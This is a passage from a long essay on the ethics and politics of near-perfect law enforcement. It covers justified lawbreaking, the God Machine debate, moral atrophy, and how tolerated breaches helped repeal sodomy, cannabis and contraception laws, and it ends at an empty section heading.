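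A list of crimes with no such mistake could still serve an unjust system. The slave states treated people as property, so helping someone escape was a kind of theft. In 1844 Jonathan Walker, a ship's captain, tried to sail seven enslaved men from Florida to the Bahamas. A federal marshal branded his hand with the letters "S.S.", for "slave stealer". Any short list would include theft, and nobody could have seen the injustice by reading the list, because it lay in the law of property. The ban on assault also served slavery when it protected slave-catchers. The philosopher John Morreall has argued that physically attacking an owner who is chasing a runaway is justifiable disobedience.

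People occasionally defend even a killing. In November 1939 Georg Elser, a German carpenter, hid a bomb in a Munich hall where Hitler was due to speak. Hitler left 13 minutes before it went off, and it killed eight other people. A device that stopped everyone from killing would have prevented Hitler's murders as well as Elser's attempt, but a device under Hitler's control would have stopped only Elser.

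A short list of prohibitions removes most occasions for justified disobedience, but not all. To limit the remaining risk, a legislature could prevent only acts that are dangerous whatever the rest of the law says, such as drunk driving. Theft and fraud depend on who the law says owns what, so it could leave those acts possible and punish them after a trial, where a jury could refuse to convict a man like Walker.

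### A right to break the law

Germany's constitution comes close to granting a legal right to break the law, though such a right sounds like a contradiction. Since 1968 it has given all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. This right would be worthless if the state had made every form of resistance impossible, so Germany has some reason to avoid devices that would do that. But the right covers only an attempt to overthrow the constitution, so it would not have protected Thoreau.

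A wider right could leave Parliament free to forbid an act and punish it every time, but bar it from making the act impossible. No major constitution contains such a rule. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to the idea behind it in December 2018, in a case about police cameras that check number plates against a list of wanted cars. It held that the check interferes with every driver's rights, even when the plate produces no match, and that people in a free society should generally be able to travel without accounting for their good conduct. The ruling protects law-abiding people from constant scrutiny but gives offenders no right to escape.

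The public allows some offenders more leeway than the courts do. According to Rich, many people feel that everyday offenders should have a "sporting chance" of getting away with it, and some American jurisdictions have banned speed traps or red-light cameras for similar reasons. Few people would give that chance to someone who committed a crime on the narrow order's list.

A moral right to disobey is easier to defend than a legal one, but philosophers disagree about who has it. Joseph Raz argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that people in a liberal state have no right to civil disobedience, because they already have lawful ways to take part in politics. He still thought that breaking the law could be right in a particular case, but a right would also protect people whose cause was mistaken. Brownlee defends such a right in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), arguing that a society should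 respect people's deepest convictions and leave them some room to act on them. She would let defendants cite these convictions as a defense in court. An automatic fine with no hearing would prevent this, so her view counts against some forms of certain punishment that King might have accepted.

Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that people can have a duty to disobey the law, sometimes covertly. She derives it partly from the ordinary duty to help someone in serious danger when the burden is reasonable. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if Delmas is right, a device that prevented anyone from rescuing a fugitive would release bystanders from their duty to help while leaving the fugitive in as much danger as before.

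### The God Machine

Günther accepts that people have no right to deviate from the law, but he thinks the possibility of deviating distinguishes a person following a norm from a machine running a program. If he is right, people lose something when violations are prevented, even if the only acts prevented are ones nobody could defend.

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson isolate this loss with a thought experiment in *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012). The God Machine is a computer that monitors every human mind and can change any of them within nanoseconds. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them decide against it or forget the idea, and they never notice. It does not interfere with small wrongs such as petty theft.

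In the original paper, Savulescu and Persson treated freedom as permission, arguing that the law already denies people the freedom to commit serious crimes, so the machine makes impossible only "what we weren't free to do". In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu admit that the machine goes further than law, because people can break a law but cannot defy the machine. They think the loss of freedom is bad in itself, but small compared with the suffering of the victims. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, cites the philosopher David DeGrazia, who similarly warns against exaggerating the value of freedom because moral behaviour matters however free it is.

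In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris, their most persistent critic, starts from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that goodness has to be a choice, and that "There is no virtue in doing what you must."

Persson and Savulescu answer with the example of a locked room. If you want to stay in the room and don't know that the door is locked, you stay freely, because the lock plays no part in your decision. In the same way, someone who decides against murder for good reasons deserves full credit, even if the machine would have stopped them had they chosen murder. The idea comes from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

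In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replies that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If officials secretly cancel your passport, you are no longer free to travel, even if you never go to the airport. He also imagines a seriously ill person who keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable. The machine replaces the pills with sugar, and the patient dies naturally without finding out.

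These examples are compatible. The locked room suggests that people can deserve credit for a choice even when they had no alternative, and the passport shows that they are still less free without one. Neither example shows how much that freedom is worth when the alternative is murder. The sugar pills are more troubling, but a machine that swapped them would exceed its instructions. Persson and Savulescu want the machine to stop the killing of people who do not consent, which doesn't cover a patient's decision about his own life.

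Harris's point about virtue also matters less for the devices that governments could really install. Jonathan Pugh notes in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that someone who loses only the freedom to act may keep the same moral motives. A drunk man whose car won't start has still chosen to drive drunk, and a sober friend who calls him a taxi has still chosen well. Both remain free to fall, in that they can still choose badly, whereas the God Machine takes away that choice.

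When punishment is certain, good motives are also harder to recognise. In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, Brownsword (2006) recalls the prison chaplain in Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange*. Doctors have used aversion therapy to stop Alex, a violent teenager, from hurting anyone, and the chaplain objects that only self-interest and fear of pain now make him behave. In the narrow order, a cashier who never steals may be honest or may expect to be caught. If she never steals in the broad order, where 98% of thieves go unpunished, her employer has better evidence that she is honest. Most shopkeepers would probably give up that evidence to end theft.

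A more serious objection concerns who controls the list. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the borderline cases. But they would also have the machine change the minds of any members who were about to permit the torture of innocent people, or to forbid something that should always be allowed. Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's account of domination in *Better living through chemistry* to argue that such a machine could make people unfree even if it intervened only against immoral choices. That seems right, because whoever wrote the permanent lists of what to forbid and what to allow would hold a power that nobody could later vote to remove. Blackstone would have been confident about what to put on those lists, but he could have been wrong.

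### Moral atrophy

Even if prevention takes away no freedom worth having, it could make people worse at judging right and wrong. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, so they need chances to act otherwise. Kerr (2010), in *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue*, fears that locks on everything could undermine the cultivation of virtue. Kerr's examples include a shopping trolley that stops at the edge of the shop's land and a golf cart that cuts out when somebody drives it towards the green. A golfer who has only used such a cart has never needed to think about the grass, and might well drive over it in an ordinary one.

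Rich describes how this could happen to someone with no wish to break the law. Without a lock, a careful person stays well under the legal limit. Once she knows that the lock will catch any real breach, she can stop being careful and rely on the lock instead. If the lock measures only alcohol, a driver who has learned to treat a running engine as permission may set off when she is too tired to drive. Rich adds that people learn from punishment what society condemns, and that they lose this lesson when nobody can commit the crime. But he also thinks that people may come to see an act they never encounter as "not done".

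The phrase "moral atrophy" comes from a 2010 article by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin about how laws are worded. She argued that a vague standard, such as a duty to act in good faith, makes people ask what they owe to one another, while an exact rule lets them stop thinking about it. On that account, a precise law could weaken moral judgment even if nobody enforced it. A narrow legal order that defined fraud in terms of dishonesty would give people more practice in moral judgment than one that listed every forbidden trick.

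The best-known evidence that penalties can displace a sense of obligation comes from day-care centres in Israel. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they did not fall when the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy. The study concerned a minor discourtesy and a small fine, so it is weak evidence about whether people would lose their aversion to killing if the police solved every murder.

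The narrow order would also leave people plenty of moral decisions. Persson and Savulescu make this point about the God Machine, under which people could still learn from lesser wrongs such as tax evasion. With only 20 prohibitions, people would have to decide for themselves about many of the 380 other acts that the broad order regulates. Moral atrophy is a much greater danger in the broad-perfect order, or under microdirectives that tell a driver what to do every minute. A shopkeeper in the narrow order who could lawfully sell cigarettes to a 14-year-old would have to decide whether to do it and would be responsible for the choice.

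## How bad laws are found out and repealed

People who never break a law can still benefit when others do. If a ban rests on a mistaken belief about how an act affects people, somebody may have to commit the act before anyone can see the mistake. Strict enforcement could therefore keep a bad law in force by preventing people from seeing the evidence against it.

In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, the privacy-software developer Moxie Marlinspike (2013) argued that perfect enforcement can keep bad laws from being repealed. He was writing soon after Colorado and Washington had legalised cannabis and Minnesota, where a sodomy law had made gay relationships criminal until 2001, had legalised same-sex marriage. Marlinspike asks readers to imagine that police in these states had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s. Few Minnesotans would have known a same-sex couple and few people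 in Colorado would have tried cannabis, so it is hard to see why a majority would have wanted either change. The 1850s are too early for cannabis, which Colorado did not ban until 1917, but hardly anyone who voted in 2012 could remember a time before the ban.

The argument is that some people break a bad law, others see what happens, opinion shifts, and a legislature or court then changes the law. Near-certain enforcement interrupts this process at the first step. People could still use free speech to argue for a change, but Marlinspike thinks argument is a poor substitute for experience because "We can only desire based on what we know."

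James Walpole reaches the same conclusion from Mill in *A Future of Perfectly Efficient Traffic Law Enforcement?* (2018), published by FEE, an American free-market foundation. Mill held that silencing an opinion deprives everyone of a chance to correct their errors, and Walpole extends this to forbidden acts. For example, he says we might never discover that self-driving cars are safe at 100 mph. This example is weak, because a manufacturer could find that out on a private track.

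### What lawbreakers can teach

Custers compares a legal system to a species. Mutations give a species variety, and its surroundings determine which variants survive. In law, breaches and lenient decisions supply the variety, and legislators and judges select what survives. Custers gives the ban on blasphemy as an example of a rule that did not survive. Many Western countries stopped enforcing it in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed it. But officials probably stopped enforcing it because opinion had already changed, so the example is weak evidence that blasphemers changed anyone's mind. Custers accepts that most breaches, like most mutations, do no good, and wants officials rather than offenders to decide which breaches to tolerate.

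Property law offers better examples. In *Property Outlaws*, Peñalver and Katyal (2007) distinguish "acquisitive" outlaws, who want the property, from "expressive" outlaws, who want to make a point. They argue that both kinds have led to productive changes in who owns what, and that the law should avoid deterring such nonviolent lawbreaking too heavily. In February 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for service. The store began serving Black customers there that July.

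In *Order with Outlaws?*, a reply to the article, the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell explains what observers can learn from such a breach. People who risk a serious penalty show how strongly they feel. They also let others see what a different rule would look like. For example, some white people with segregationist leanings changed their minds when they saw real customers waiting at a counter. Widespread breach can also be a sign of a problem elsewhere, as when people sleep in empty buildings because they have no lawful alternative.

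Most breaches teach nobody anything, though, and Fennell mainly asks how to identify the ones that do. The students at the counter were willing to pay for their meals and challenged only the owner's power to refuse them, whereas a shoplifter who takes a scarf offered at a fair price just wants it for nothing. Fennell suggests paying most attention to people who override an owner's veto over something with no good substitute.

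Her account also distinguishes punishment that is certain from prevention. A heavy penalty leaves the lawbreaker's message intact and may strengthen it, because only someone who cares a great deal will accept the penalty. A court order or police action that stops the breach before the public hears of it "would indeed have an information-muffling effect". If the doors of the Greensboro store had locked automatically when a Black customer approached, nobody would have seen the students at the counter.

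In *Property In-Laws*, another reply, Nicole Garnett doubts that outlaws do much to loosen rigid laws and suspects that they usually respond to a property system that is already unstable. That may describe squatters on a frontier where title was uncertain, but segregation in Greensboro was a settled practice. In *Property Outlaws*, a post about Peñalver and Katyal's later book, the law professor Michael Dorf (2010) expects their thesis to hold in other areas of law, with exceptions such as murder, which he notes nobody proposes to legalize during a gang war.

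### Sodomy laws before *Lawrence v. Texas*

Until 1962 sodomy was a felony in every American state. That year Illinois became the first to drop the penalties for consenting adults when it adopted parts of a model criminal code from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Few gay people in Illinois lived openly, so the change there came mainly from debate among experts.

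The experts did have some evidence from lawbreakers. In 1948 the biologist Alfred Kinsey had reported that 37% of the American men in his survey had had a sexual experience with another man since adolescence. His sample was unrepresentative and the figure is probably too high, but it made the law look absurd. If police had caught every offender, many of the men Kinsey interviewed would have been in prison.

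No other state followed Illinois for almost a decade, and in 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Over the next 17 years the number of states with such laws fell from 25 to 13, according to *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought gay relations between consenting adults should be legal rose from 32% in the summer of 1986 to 60% in May 2003. The share who said that a friend, relative or colleague had come out to them as gay rose from 24% in 1985 to 75% in 2013.

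This fits Marlinspike's four steps well, although people seldom saw the illegal act. They got to know neighbours and colleagues who were open about their lives, and who could be open because the police rarely pursued what they did at home. Texas admitted in 1994 that it had not prosecuted anyone for private acts between consenting adults, according to an extract from the *Lawrence* opinion at the National Constitution Center.

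Experience elsewhere seems to have been a weak substitute for experience at home. France removed sodomy from its criminal code in 1791, 170 years before Illinois did, so American legislators had long been able to study a large country without such a law. Illinois's repeal should have been easier for Texans to learn from, yet Texas kept its ban for another four decades.

A rare case of enforcement ended the sodomy laws in the United States. In 1998 police in Houston answered a report of a weapons disturbance, entered John Lawrence's apartment and arrested him and Tyron Garner for having sex. The two men spent the night in custody, and a court later fined each of them $200 plus $141.25 in costs. Dale Carpenter, a law professor who interviewed many of the people involved, doubts that they were having sex at all. The Supreme Court struck down the Texas law and every similar law in the country,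 giving weight to the long pattern of non-enforcement.

### Cannabis and the polls

Cannabis users broke the law far more often and more visibly. In 2010 American police made about 750,000 arrests for possession, while some 17 million people had used the drug in the past month, according to a government survey. Even if each of them used it only once a month, police made fewer than one arrest for every 250 uses.

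Gallup has asked Americans both whether they have tried cannabis and whether it should be legal.

| Year | Had tried cannabis | Wanted it legal |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 4% | 12% |
| 1977 | 24% | 28% |
| 1985 | 33% | 23% |
| 2013 | 38% | 58% |
| 2023 | 50% | 70% |

If trying marijuana changed people's minds, support for legalisation should rise with the share of people who have tried it. Both rose until 1977, but by 1985 more people had tried it and fewer wanted it legal. Over the next 28 years support rose by 35 percentage points while the share who had tried it rose by only five, so something else must explain most of the rise in support. Older opponents died, and people heard more about the costs of arrests and about medical use, which California's voters legalised in 1996.

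The history of medical cannabis shows how lawful research and law-breaking can work together. In 1971 researchers in Los Angeles reported that smoking cannabis lowered the pressure inside the eye. High pressure can blind people with glaucoma. Two years later Robert Randall, who was losing his sight to the disease, noticed that the drug helped him and began growing it. Police arrested him in 1975. The court accepted his defence of necessity in 1976, and the federal government then supplied him with cannabis. Randall had turned a discovery that scientists made without him into a legal claim that other patients could also make.

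About 55% of voters in both Colorado and Washington approved legal sales of cannabis in 2012, and by the end of 2024 adults could use it lawfully in 24 states. The later states could study the results in Colorado instead of relying on evidence from illegal users. But cannabis remained illegal under federal law, and Colorado's shops stayed open only because the Justice Department announced in 2013 that it would mostly leave them alone. If federal agents had enforced that law against 99% of breaches, the later states would have had no results from Colorado to study.

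Tolerated lawbreaking probably sped up both changes. It mattered less in starting them, since experts began the reform of the sodomy laws and laboratory researchers found one of the drug's medical uses.

### Grant's argument for strict enforcement

Ulysses Grant believed almost the opposite of Marlinspike. In his inaugural address on 4 March 1869, he promised to enforce every law whether or not he approved of it. He said he knew of no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution" (reprinted in Joy, *President Grant's First Inaugural Address*).

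Steven Foster gives a modern version of this argument in the Anchoring Truths essay, though he rejects perfect enforcement on other grounds. He expects that if cameras caught every driver who was 1 mph over the speed limit, people would complain until their representatives raised the limit. A commenter called Brian, writing under the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *The Value of Breaking the Law* (2013), argued that when officials let most people ignore a law, those people already enjoy the benefits of repeal and have little reason to campaign for it.

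Dorf gives a different reason why tolerated speeding does not raise American speed limits. Drivers expect to get away with going 5 or 10 mph over the limit, and legislators fear that drivers would exceed a higher limit by the same amount. Neither explanation easily accounts for the national limit of 55 mph, which Congress imposed in 1974. Drivers broke it on a huge scale, yet Congress relaxed it in 1987 and repealed it in 1995, which suggests that lax enforcement can slow repeal without preventing it.

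Grant also assumed that officials would apply a strict law to everybody. Another commenter on Schneier's post, paul, predicted that a society with perfect enforcement would either change its laws or give some people a formal privilege to ignore them, as aristocrats had before the French Revolution. If legislators and their friends were exempt from speed cameras, the people best able to change the speed limit would feel no need to do so.

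### Laws that nobody enforces

Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879. By 1961 the state's pharmacies sold them openly, and the only known prosecution, of two doctors and a nurse around 1940, had ended when the state dropped the charges. Bills to repeal the ban had repeatedly failed. Married women who faced dangerous pregnancies sued with their doctor, Lee Buxton. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961) the Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, mainly because the plaintiffs faced no realistic threat of prosecution.

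The ban still did harm, because birth-control clinics had stayed closed since the 1940 case. Women who could pay a private doctor got contraceptives, but many poorer women did not. In November 1961 Buxton and Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood League, opened a clinic in New Haven. The ban had almost never been enforced in its 82 years, but police arrested them within ten days, and a court fined each $100. The prosecution gave the Supreme Court a live case, and it struck down the ban in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), less than four years after the clinic opened.

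Some legal systems deal with such laws through desuetude, the doctrine that a statute lapses after long disuse. Scots law applies it to Acts of the old Scottish Parliament, but English law does not recognise it. American courts generally do not recognise it either, and West Virginia is the main exception. In 1992 its highest court set three conditions: the law must forbid something that is not wrong in itself, people must have broken it openly and widely for a long time, and officials must have conspicuously declined to enforce it. A court applying this test in Connecticut could probably have ended the contraception ban without waiting for anyone to be arrested.

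Desuetude, the rule that a law lapses through long disuse, would also end some good laws. In 1872 and 1873 the local legislature in Washington, D.C., required restaurants to serve well-behaved customers of any race. Officials then ignored these laws for about 75 years while the city's restaurants became segregated. In 1950 Thompson's restaurant refused to serve the civil-rights campaigner Mary Church Terrell. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that disuse had not repealed the laws, so the city's restaurants had to serve customers of any race.

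Where disuse does not void a law, an unenforced law can still affect people whom no prosecutor would charge. In 1995 Virginia's highest court gave custody of Sharon Bottoms's young son to his grandmother, partly because Bottoms's relationship with another woman involved acts that were felonies in the state. A law can also stay on the statute book after a court strikes it down. A court struck down Minnesota's sodomy law in 2001, but the legislature did not repeal it until 2023. Eleven states still had such statutes in October 2026, although prosecutors cannot use them.

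### Prohibition and the cameras

National Prohibition was far from stringently enforced, though people often give it as the first example of Grant's claim because it lasted less than 14 years, from January 1920 to December 1933. It began with only about 1,500 federal agents for more than 100 million people, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at first, then recovered to 60 or 70%.

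The law did become harsher towards the end. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum sentence for a first offence of selling alcohol from six months to five years. Michigan had recently sent Etta Mae Miller, a mother of ten, to prison for life after a fourth liquor conviction, and newspapers across the country took up her case. These sentences helped turn opinion against Prohibition, as Grant would have expected. But the Depression also made legal alcohol attractive as a source of jobs and taxes, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

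Traffic cameras come closer to the enforcement that Grant had in mind, and the results do not support his view. Hawaii ended its speed cameras in 2002 and Ontario banned them in 2025, but both kept the speed limits that had produced the tickets. Houston's voters rejected red-light cameras in 2010, but running a red light remained illegal. Drivers who resent strict enforcement can demand either a milder law or weaker enforcement. They seem to prefer weaker enforcement, perhaps because they want other people to keep to the limit.

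Grant's argument therefore holds only if the government cannot quietly stop enforcing a law. A narrow order would have to commit to enforcing every prohibition on its list, for example by requiring a public vote before officials could switch off any camera. Voters who disliked a prohibition could then get relief only by changing it.

### Who bears the law, and who remembers life without it

Grant's method works better when a law burdens more voters. Suppose 60% of voters would each break a law once a year. If officials punish 99% of breaches, 59.4% of voters have a new grievance every year, which is enough to win an election. If officials punish 2%, only 1.2% do. But if the law burdens just 3% of voters, even perfect enforcement gives at most 3% a grievance, and the other 97% may not care.

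A grievance is also of little use to people who can't vote. Custers gives the example of apartheid in South Africa, where the procedures for changing the laws were as unfair as the laws themselves. Stricter enforcement there would have caused more suffering without adding votes against the system. Even in a democracy, people punished under a law may lose the chance to vote against it, since many American states take the vote from people convicted of felonies.

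Most Americans who voted in 1932 remembered when drinking was legal, before 1920, so they knew what Prohibition had taken from them. If the police had prevented all drinking for 60 years, most voters would never have tasted beer or seen anyone drink it safely, and they might have believed whatever they heard about it. Grant's method works best in the first few years of a new law. Marlinspike's argument becomes stronger as people forget life before the law, and is strongest for acts that were never legal within living memory.

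The act also has to stay visible. A cannabis user who smokes alone and tells nobody gives the neighbours no evidence. Breaking the law openly gives them more, but it normally brings a penalty, so people will keep doing it only if the penalty is small or officials refrain from imposing it.

Strict enforcement is a good way to get a bad law repealed when the law burdens a large group of voters who remember living without it. Sodomy laws burden a small minority and have usually been in force for centuries, so strict enforcement would probably have kept them in place for longer.

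### Juries and light sentences

Jurors can show that a law is bad even if the police catch everyone who breaks it. In early nineteenth-century England forgery carried the death penalty, and juries often refused to convict because they thought hanging too harsh. In 1830 bankers from more than 200 towns asked Parliament to abolish the penalty because they were losing money to forgers who went free. Parliament abolished it for most forgeries two years later.

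In Missoula, Montana, in 2010, so many potential jurors said they would not convict a man for possessing about a sixteenth of an ounce of cannabis that the lawyers settled the case before trial. An automatic fine would have given those jurors no chance to object. Montana's voters legalised the drug in 2020.

Juries have also used this power to protect people who committed terrible crimes. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took just over an hour to acquit the two men who had murdered Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. The men admitted the killing to a magazine a few months later. An acquittal is therefore a reason to re-examine the law, and sometimes the jury.

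A court can also convict and impose a light sentence, as Dutch judges did with doctors who ended patients' lives at their request. In 1971 Geertruida Postma, a doctor, gave her mother a fatal dose of morphine after her mother had repeatedly asked to die. She admitted it, and in 1973 a court gave her a suspended sentence of one week. Other doctors then acted openly and defended themselves in court, and judges gradually worked out the conditions that could justify such a killing. A statute based largely on those conditions took effect in 2002.

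This history matters for the narrow order because killing is one of its 20 crimes. Dutch society learned about euthanasia from doctors whom the authorities knew about, so near-certain detection would not necessarily have prevented this learning. A mandatory life sentence would have prevented it, and so would a device that locked away the morphine.

### Finding out without breaking the law

The narrow order starts with an advantage over the broad one, because people can lawfully try the 380 acts it does not prohibit. If its list had omitted cannabis, people could have learned what the drug does without breaking the law. They would need to break the law only if one of the 20 prohibitions were wrong or covered cases it should not. A government could look for such mistakes in several other ways.

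A state that always enforces its laws could license experiments to find out which ones are bad. In 1994 Switzerland began prescribing heroin to people with severe addictions and studying the results. Participants' health improved and they committed fewer crimes. In 2008, 68% of voters approved making the treatment permanent. However, licensing works only if officials already suspect that the law may be wrong. In 1950, for example, no American state would have licensed same-sex couples to live together so that researchers could study them.

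When laws vary from place to place, each government needs less foresight. The Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. One of Schneier's commenters similarly replied to Marlinspike that people could try forbidden things somewhere else. Another responded that people must first be able to leave home and find a place that will let them in. Poor people often cannot do either. The local government also needs real power over the matter, which Colorado had only by federal permission.

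An expiry date forces legislators to either renew a law or let it lapse. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. But a deadline alone brings no new evidence, and legislators can treat renewal as routine. Sixteen surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. An expiry date would be more useful if the law also let a few towns suspend the prohibition in its last two years, so that legislators could compare places with and without it. A legislature could reasonably allow this for a ban on drug sales, but not for a ban on assault.

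Custers suggests a "comply-or-explain" rule that would let officers decline to enforce a law if they recorded why. Such records would show legislators where a prohibition repeatedly caught people it should not. But if police had recorded a reason each time they ignored a same-sex couple, they would have compiled a list of couples that less tolerant successors could use. The records should therefore describe the case without naming anyone.

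Courts could also hear a challenge before anybody breaks the law. American courts allow this when the challenger faces a credible threat of prosecution, and the plaintiffs in *Poe* lost because Connecticut had left its law unenforced. In a narrow order that punished 99% of breaches, the threat would be obvious. A couple who wanted to use contraceptives could go to court instead of opening a clinic and waiting for the police.

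## Whether a narrow law stays narrow

In a narrow order, the legislature can repeal its mistakes, but it can also add new prohibitions. The comparison between the two orders has assumed that a country can decide how much to prohibit separately from how strictly to enforce it. If strict enforcement makes legislators want more laws, the list of 20 prohibitions could grow back towards 400, and people would end up in the broad-perfect order. If it makes them want fewer, a narrow law would tend to stay narrow.

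### Why legislators and prosecutors like broad codes

*The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (Stuntz, 2001) gives the best-known explanation of why American criminal codes are so broad. It argues that legislators and prosecutors both gain from broad codes. Legislators win votes by creating a crime after a public outrage, and they lose few by drafting it too broadly because they can rely on prosecutors to leave most voters alone.

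A broad code helps prosecutors by giving them offences that are easier to prove. A prosecutor who cannot prove that a man sold drugs may be able to prove that he had a large amount of them, which is enough if the law treats having that much as dealing. Overlapping charges also add up to a frightening sentence, which persuades many defendants to plead guilty. Stuntz calls prosecutors the system's "real lawmakers" and thinks anyone who reads a criminal code to learn what leads to prison will be "seriously misled".

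Near-certain enforcement would weaken both motives. Legislators could no longer count on prosecutors to spare their voters, and prosecutors would have less need for a substitute offence if a sensor gave them proof of the offence they actually suspected.

### How many federal crimes are there?

Nobody knows how many crimes American federal law contains. Congress has scattered them through a code of more than 30 million words, and it has no standard phrase for creating a crime. The main counts used different methods, and not all of them covered the same thing.

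| Count | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, 1980s | Lawyers read the code page by page | About 3,000 crimes |
| American Bar Association, 1998 | Search for forms of "fine" and "imprison" | 1,020 sections and subsections |
| John Baker, a law professor, 2008 | Update of the earlier counts | At least 4,450 crimes |
| Heritage Foundation and Mercatus Center, 2022 | Search for 12 legal phrases | 1,510 sections, with an estimated 5,199 crimes |
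| Stanford University, 2025 | A language model reads the provisions | 1,983 provisions |

When a section covered several traditional offences, such as theft and fraud, the Justice Department's lawyers counted each one as a crime, but they counted a section with several newer offences as one crime. Baker (2014) noted in testimony to Congress that the figure of 4,450 crimes left out regulations that carry criminal penalties.

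Keyword searches can also pick up laws that don't create crimes. In *Count the Code*, Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022) checked 100 sections containing some form of "fine" and found that only 28 created a crime. The word also appears in laws about civil penalties and in one about gifts of fine art. They settled on 12 longer phrases, such as "shall be guilty of", and found that 98 of 100 sections containing at least one of them created a crime. They found no crimes in 100 sections with none of the phrases.

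That last check was too small. In *What Is the Law?* (2025), Surani, Gailmard and colleagues gave a language model each provision with the definitions and surrounding text needed to understand it. The model found 514 criminal provisions that the phrase search had missed, and 98% of the results sampled were correct. If about 514 of the remaining 47,000 or so sections create a crime, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about a third of the time.

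McLaughlin (2024), in *Quantifying Overcriminalization in Federal Law*, ran the phrase search on federal regulations and estimated that they add 2,157 to 2,876 crimes, for a total of 7,000 to 8,000. The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands. The estimates differ so much partly because a statute can make it a crime to break any regulation issued under it, so a regulation may carry a prison sentence without containing any of the 12 phrases.

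These totals are a poor measure of how much the law restricts people. McLaughlin mentions one paragraph, on damage to aircraft, that lists eight separate crimes. It adds eight to the total but restricts almost no one except people planning to sabotage a plane.

The timing of the growth also complicates Stuntz's explanation. McLaughlin estimates that the number of statutory crimes rose from 3,825 in 1994 to 5,199 in 2019, but more than half of the increase came by 1996. After that, Congress added fewer than 30 a year on average. The early growth came during a tough-on-crime campaign, when the federal prison population was also growing quickly, so weak enforcement cannot be the only reason that codes expand.

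Darryl Brown, another law professor, disputes the idea that criminal codes only ever expand. *Tales of Democracy’s Dysfunction are Greatly Exaggerated* examines the states, which carry out more than 90% of American criminal enforcement. State legislatures routinely reject bills to create crimes, and they also repeal old crimes and reduce punishments. Brown considers overcriminalisation a modest problem in the states, partly because elected prosecutors ignore the silly offences that remain. Their discretion makes a broad law less worrying, but they would have none if the law were always enforced.

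### Law creep

Weak enforcement can also make a law narrower in practice, even if its text stays the same. Morse calls this "law creep" and gives the example of frequent-flyer miles. When an employee earns miles on a work trip and spends them on a holiday, the miles should count as taxable income under ordinary tax principles. In 2002 the American tax authority announced that it would not try to collect this tax. Employees now treat loyalty points from hotels, shops and credit cards as untaxed too, although the announcement covered only business travel. Morse doubts that the government would be willing to challenge this practice.

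Morse warns that effective automated enforcement could cause creep in the opposite direction. Suppose the government made tax software makers liable for every error that led a customer to underpay. A maker that could sell a cautious product for the same price would have no reason to help its customers claim a doubtful deduction. Morse calls this "reverse capture" and sees signs of it already. TurboTax, which prepares tens of millions of returns, copies the government's forms and instructions, which are often more cautious than the law requires.

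A narrow set of laws could therefore become broader without a vote. If software screened every advertisement for fraud, and its manufacturer paid for each fraud it missed but nothing for each honest advertisement it blocked, the manufacturer would gradually treat more sales talk as dishonest, even though the list would still have 20 prohibitions. Preventing this would require the manufacturer to pay for both kinds of mistake.

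### Cheaper to apply but harder to ignore

Once a government can enforce one law almost every time, legislators can also expect the next law to be easier to enforce. A town that bans littering today has to pay wardens to watch the streets, but if cameras already cover them, it only has to change some software. Steven Foster argues in the Anchoring Truths essay that the power to monitor people will "whet the appetite" for regulating them, and imagines a government that takes $5 from a citizen's bank account for every micro-aggression.

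*Imagining Perfect Surveillance* points out that better monitoring also makes more complicated laws possible. A road charge that varies by street and by minute, for example, would be pointless unless somebody could track every car.

On the other hand, a law enforced against everyone who breaks it can provoke far more opposition. In the forthcoming article described at Legal Theory Blog, Tokson analyses how politics changes when enforcement targets everyone instead of "a narrow set of politically disadvantaged suspects". Justice Robert Jackson made a related argument in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), a Supreme Court case about advertisements on vehicles. He wrote that officials who can apply a law to only a few people escape the political retribution they might face if it affected more.

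Two American laws fit this argument. The seat-belt interlock affected everyone who bought a new car, and Congress ended the requirement little more than a year after the first of those cars went on sale. The federal law on crack cocaine affected far fewer people. In 1986 Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. In most years more than 80% of the people sentenced for federal crack offences were Black. Congress did not reduce the 100-to-1 ratio until 2010, and then only to 18 to 1.

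The interlock and the crack law differ in many other ways, since one irritated drivers and the other concerned a drug that voters feared. But they suggest that catching everyone who breaks a law creates strong opposition only when many voters break it or want to.

### A legislature considers two bans

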